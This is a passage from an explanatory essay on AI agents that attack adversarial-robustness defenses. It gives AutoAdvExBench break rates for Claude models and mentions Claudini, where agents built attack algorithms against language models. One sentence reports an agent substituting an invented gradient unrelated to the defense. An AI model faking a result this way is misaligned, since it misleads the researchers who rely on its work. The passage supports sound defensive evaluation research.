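The agents failed on twenty defenses before they could begin an attack, often because the code was complicated. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, but this was due to software problems, not robustness. At later stages, the agents ran into obfuscated gradients, the subject of the ICLR 2018 study. They could take steps along the gradient without getting any closer to an adversarial example, and they never found the right correction. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable component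 with an invented gradient unrelated to the defense.

The published version, *AutoAdvExBench*, gives higher figures from newer models.

| Attacker | Simplified defenses broken | Published defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 are almost equal on the simplified defenses, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many of the published ones. Success on the simplified defenses is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will cope with real research code. Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%, because some defenses may keep more than half their accuracy under any attack. These results are for 2025 models, and the agents of late 2026 are much better programmers, so they could probably score well above 37%.

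Agents can also devise new attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they worked without human help to develop attack algorithms against language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper proposes such automated search as the minimum standard for evaluating a defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack still can't adapt to each defense, but an agent can read a defense's code and write a new attack for it. A designer with access to such an agent has little excuse for publishing a robustness claim without first running the agent against the defense.
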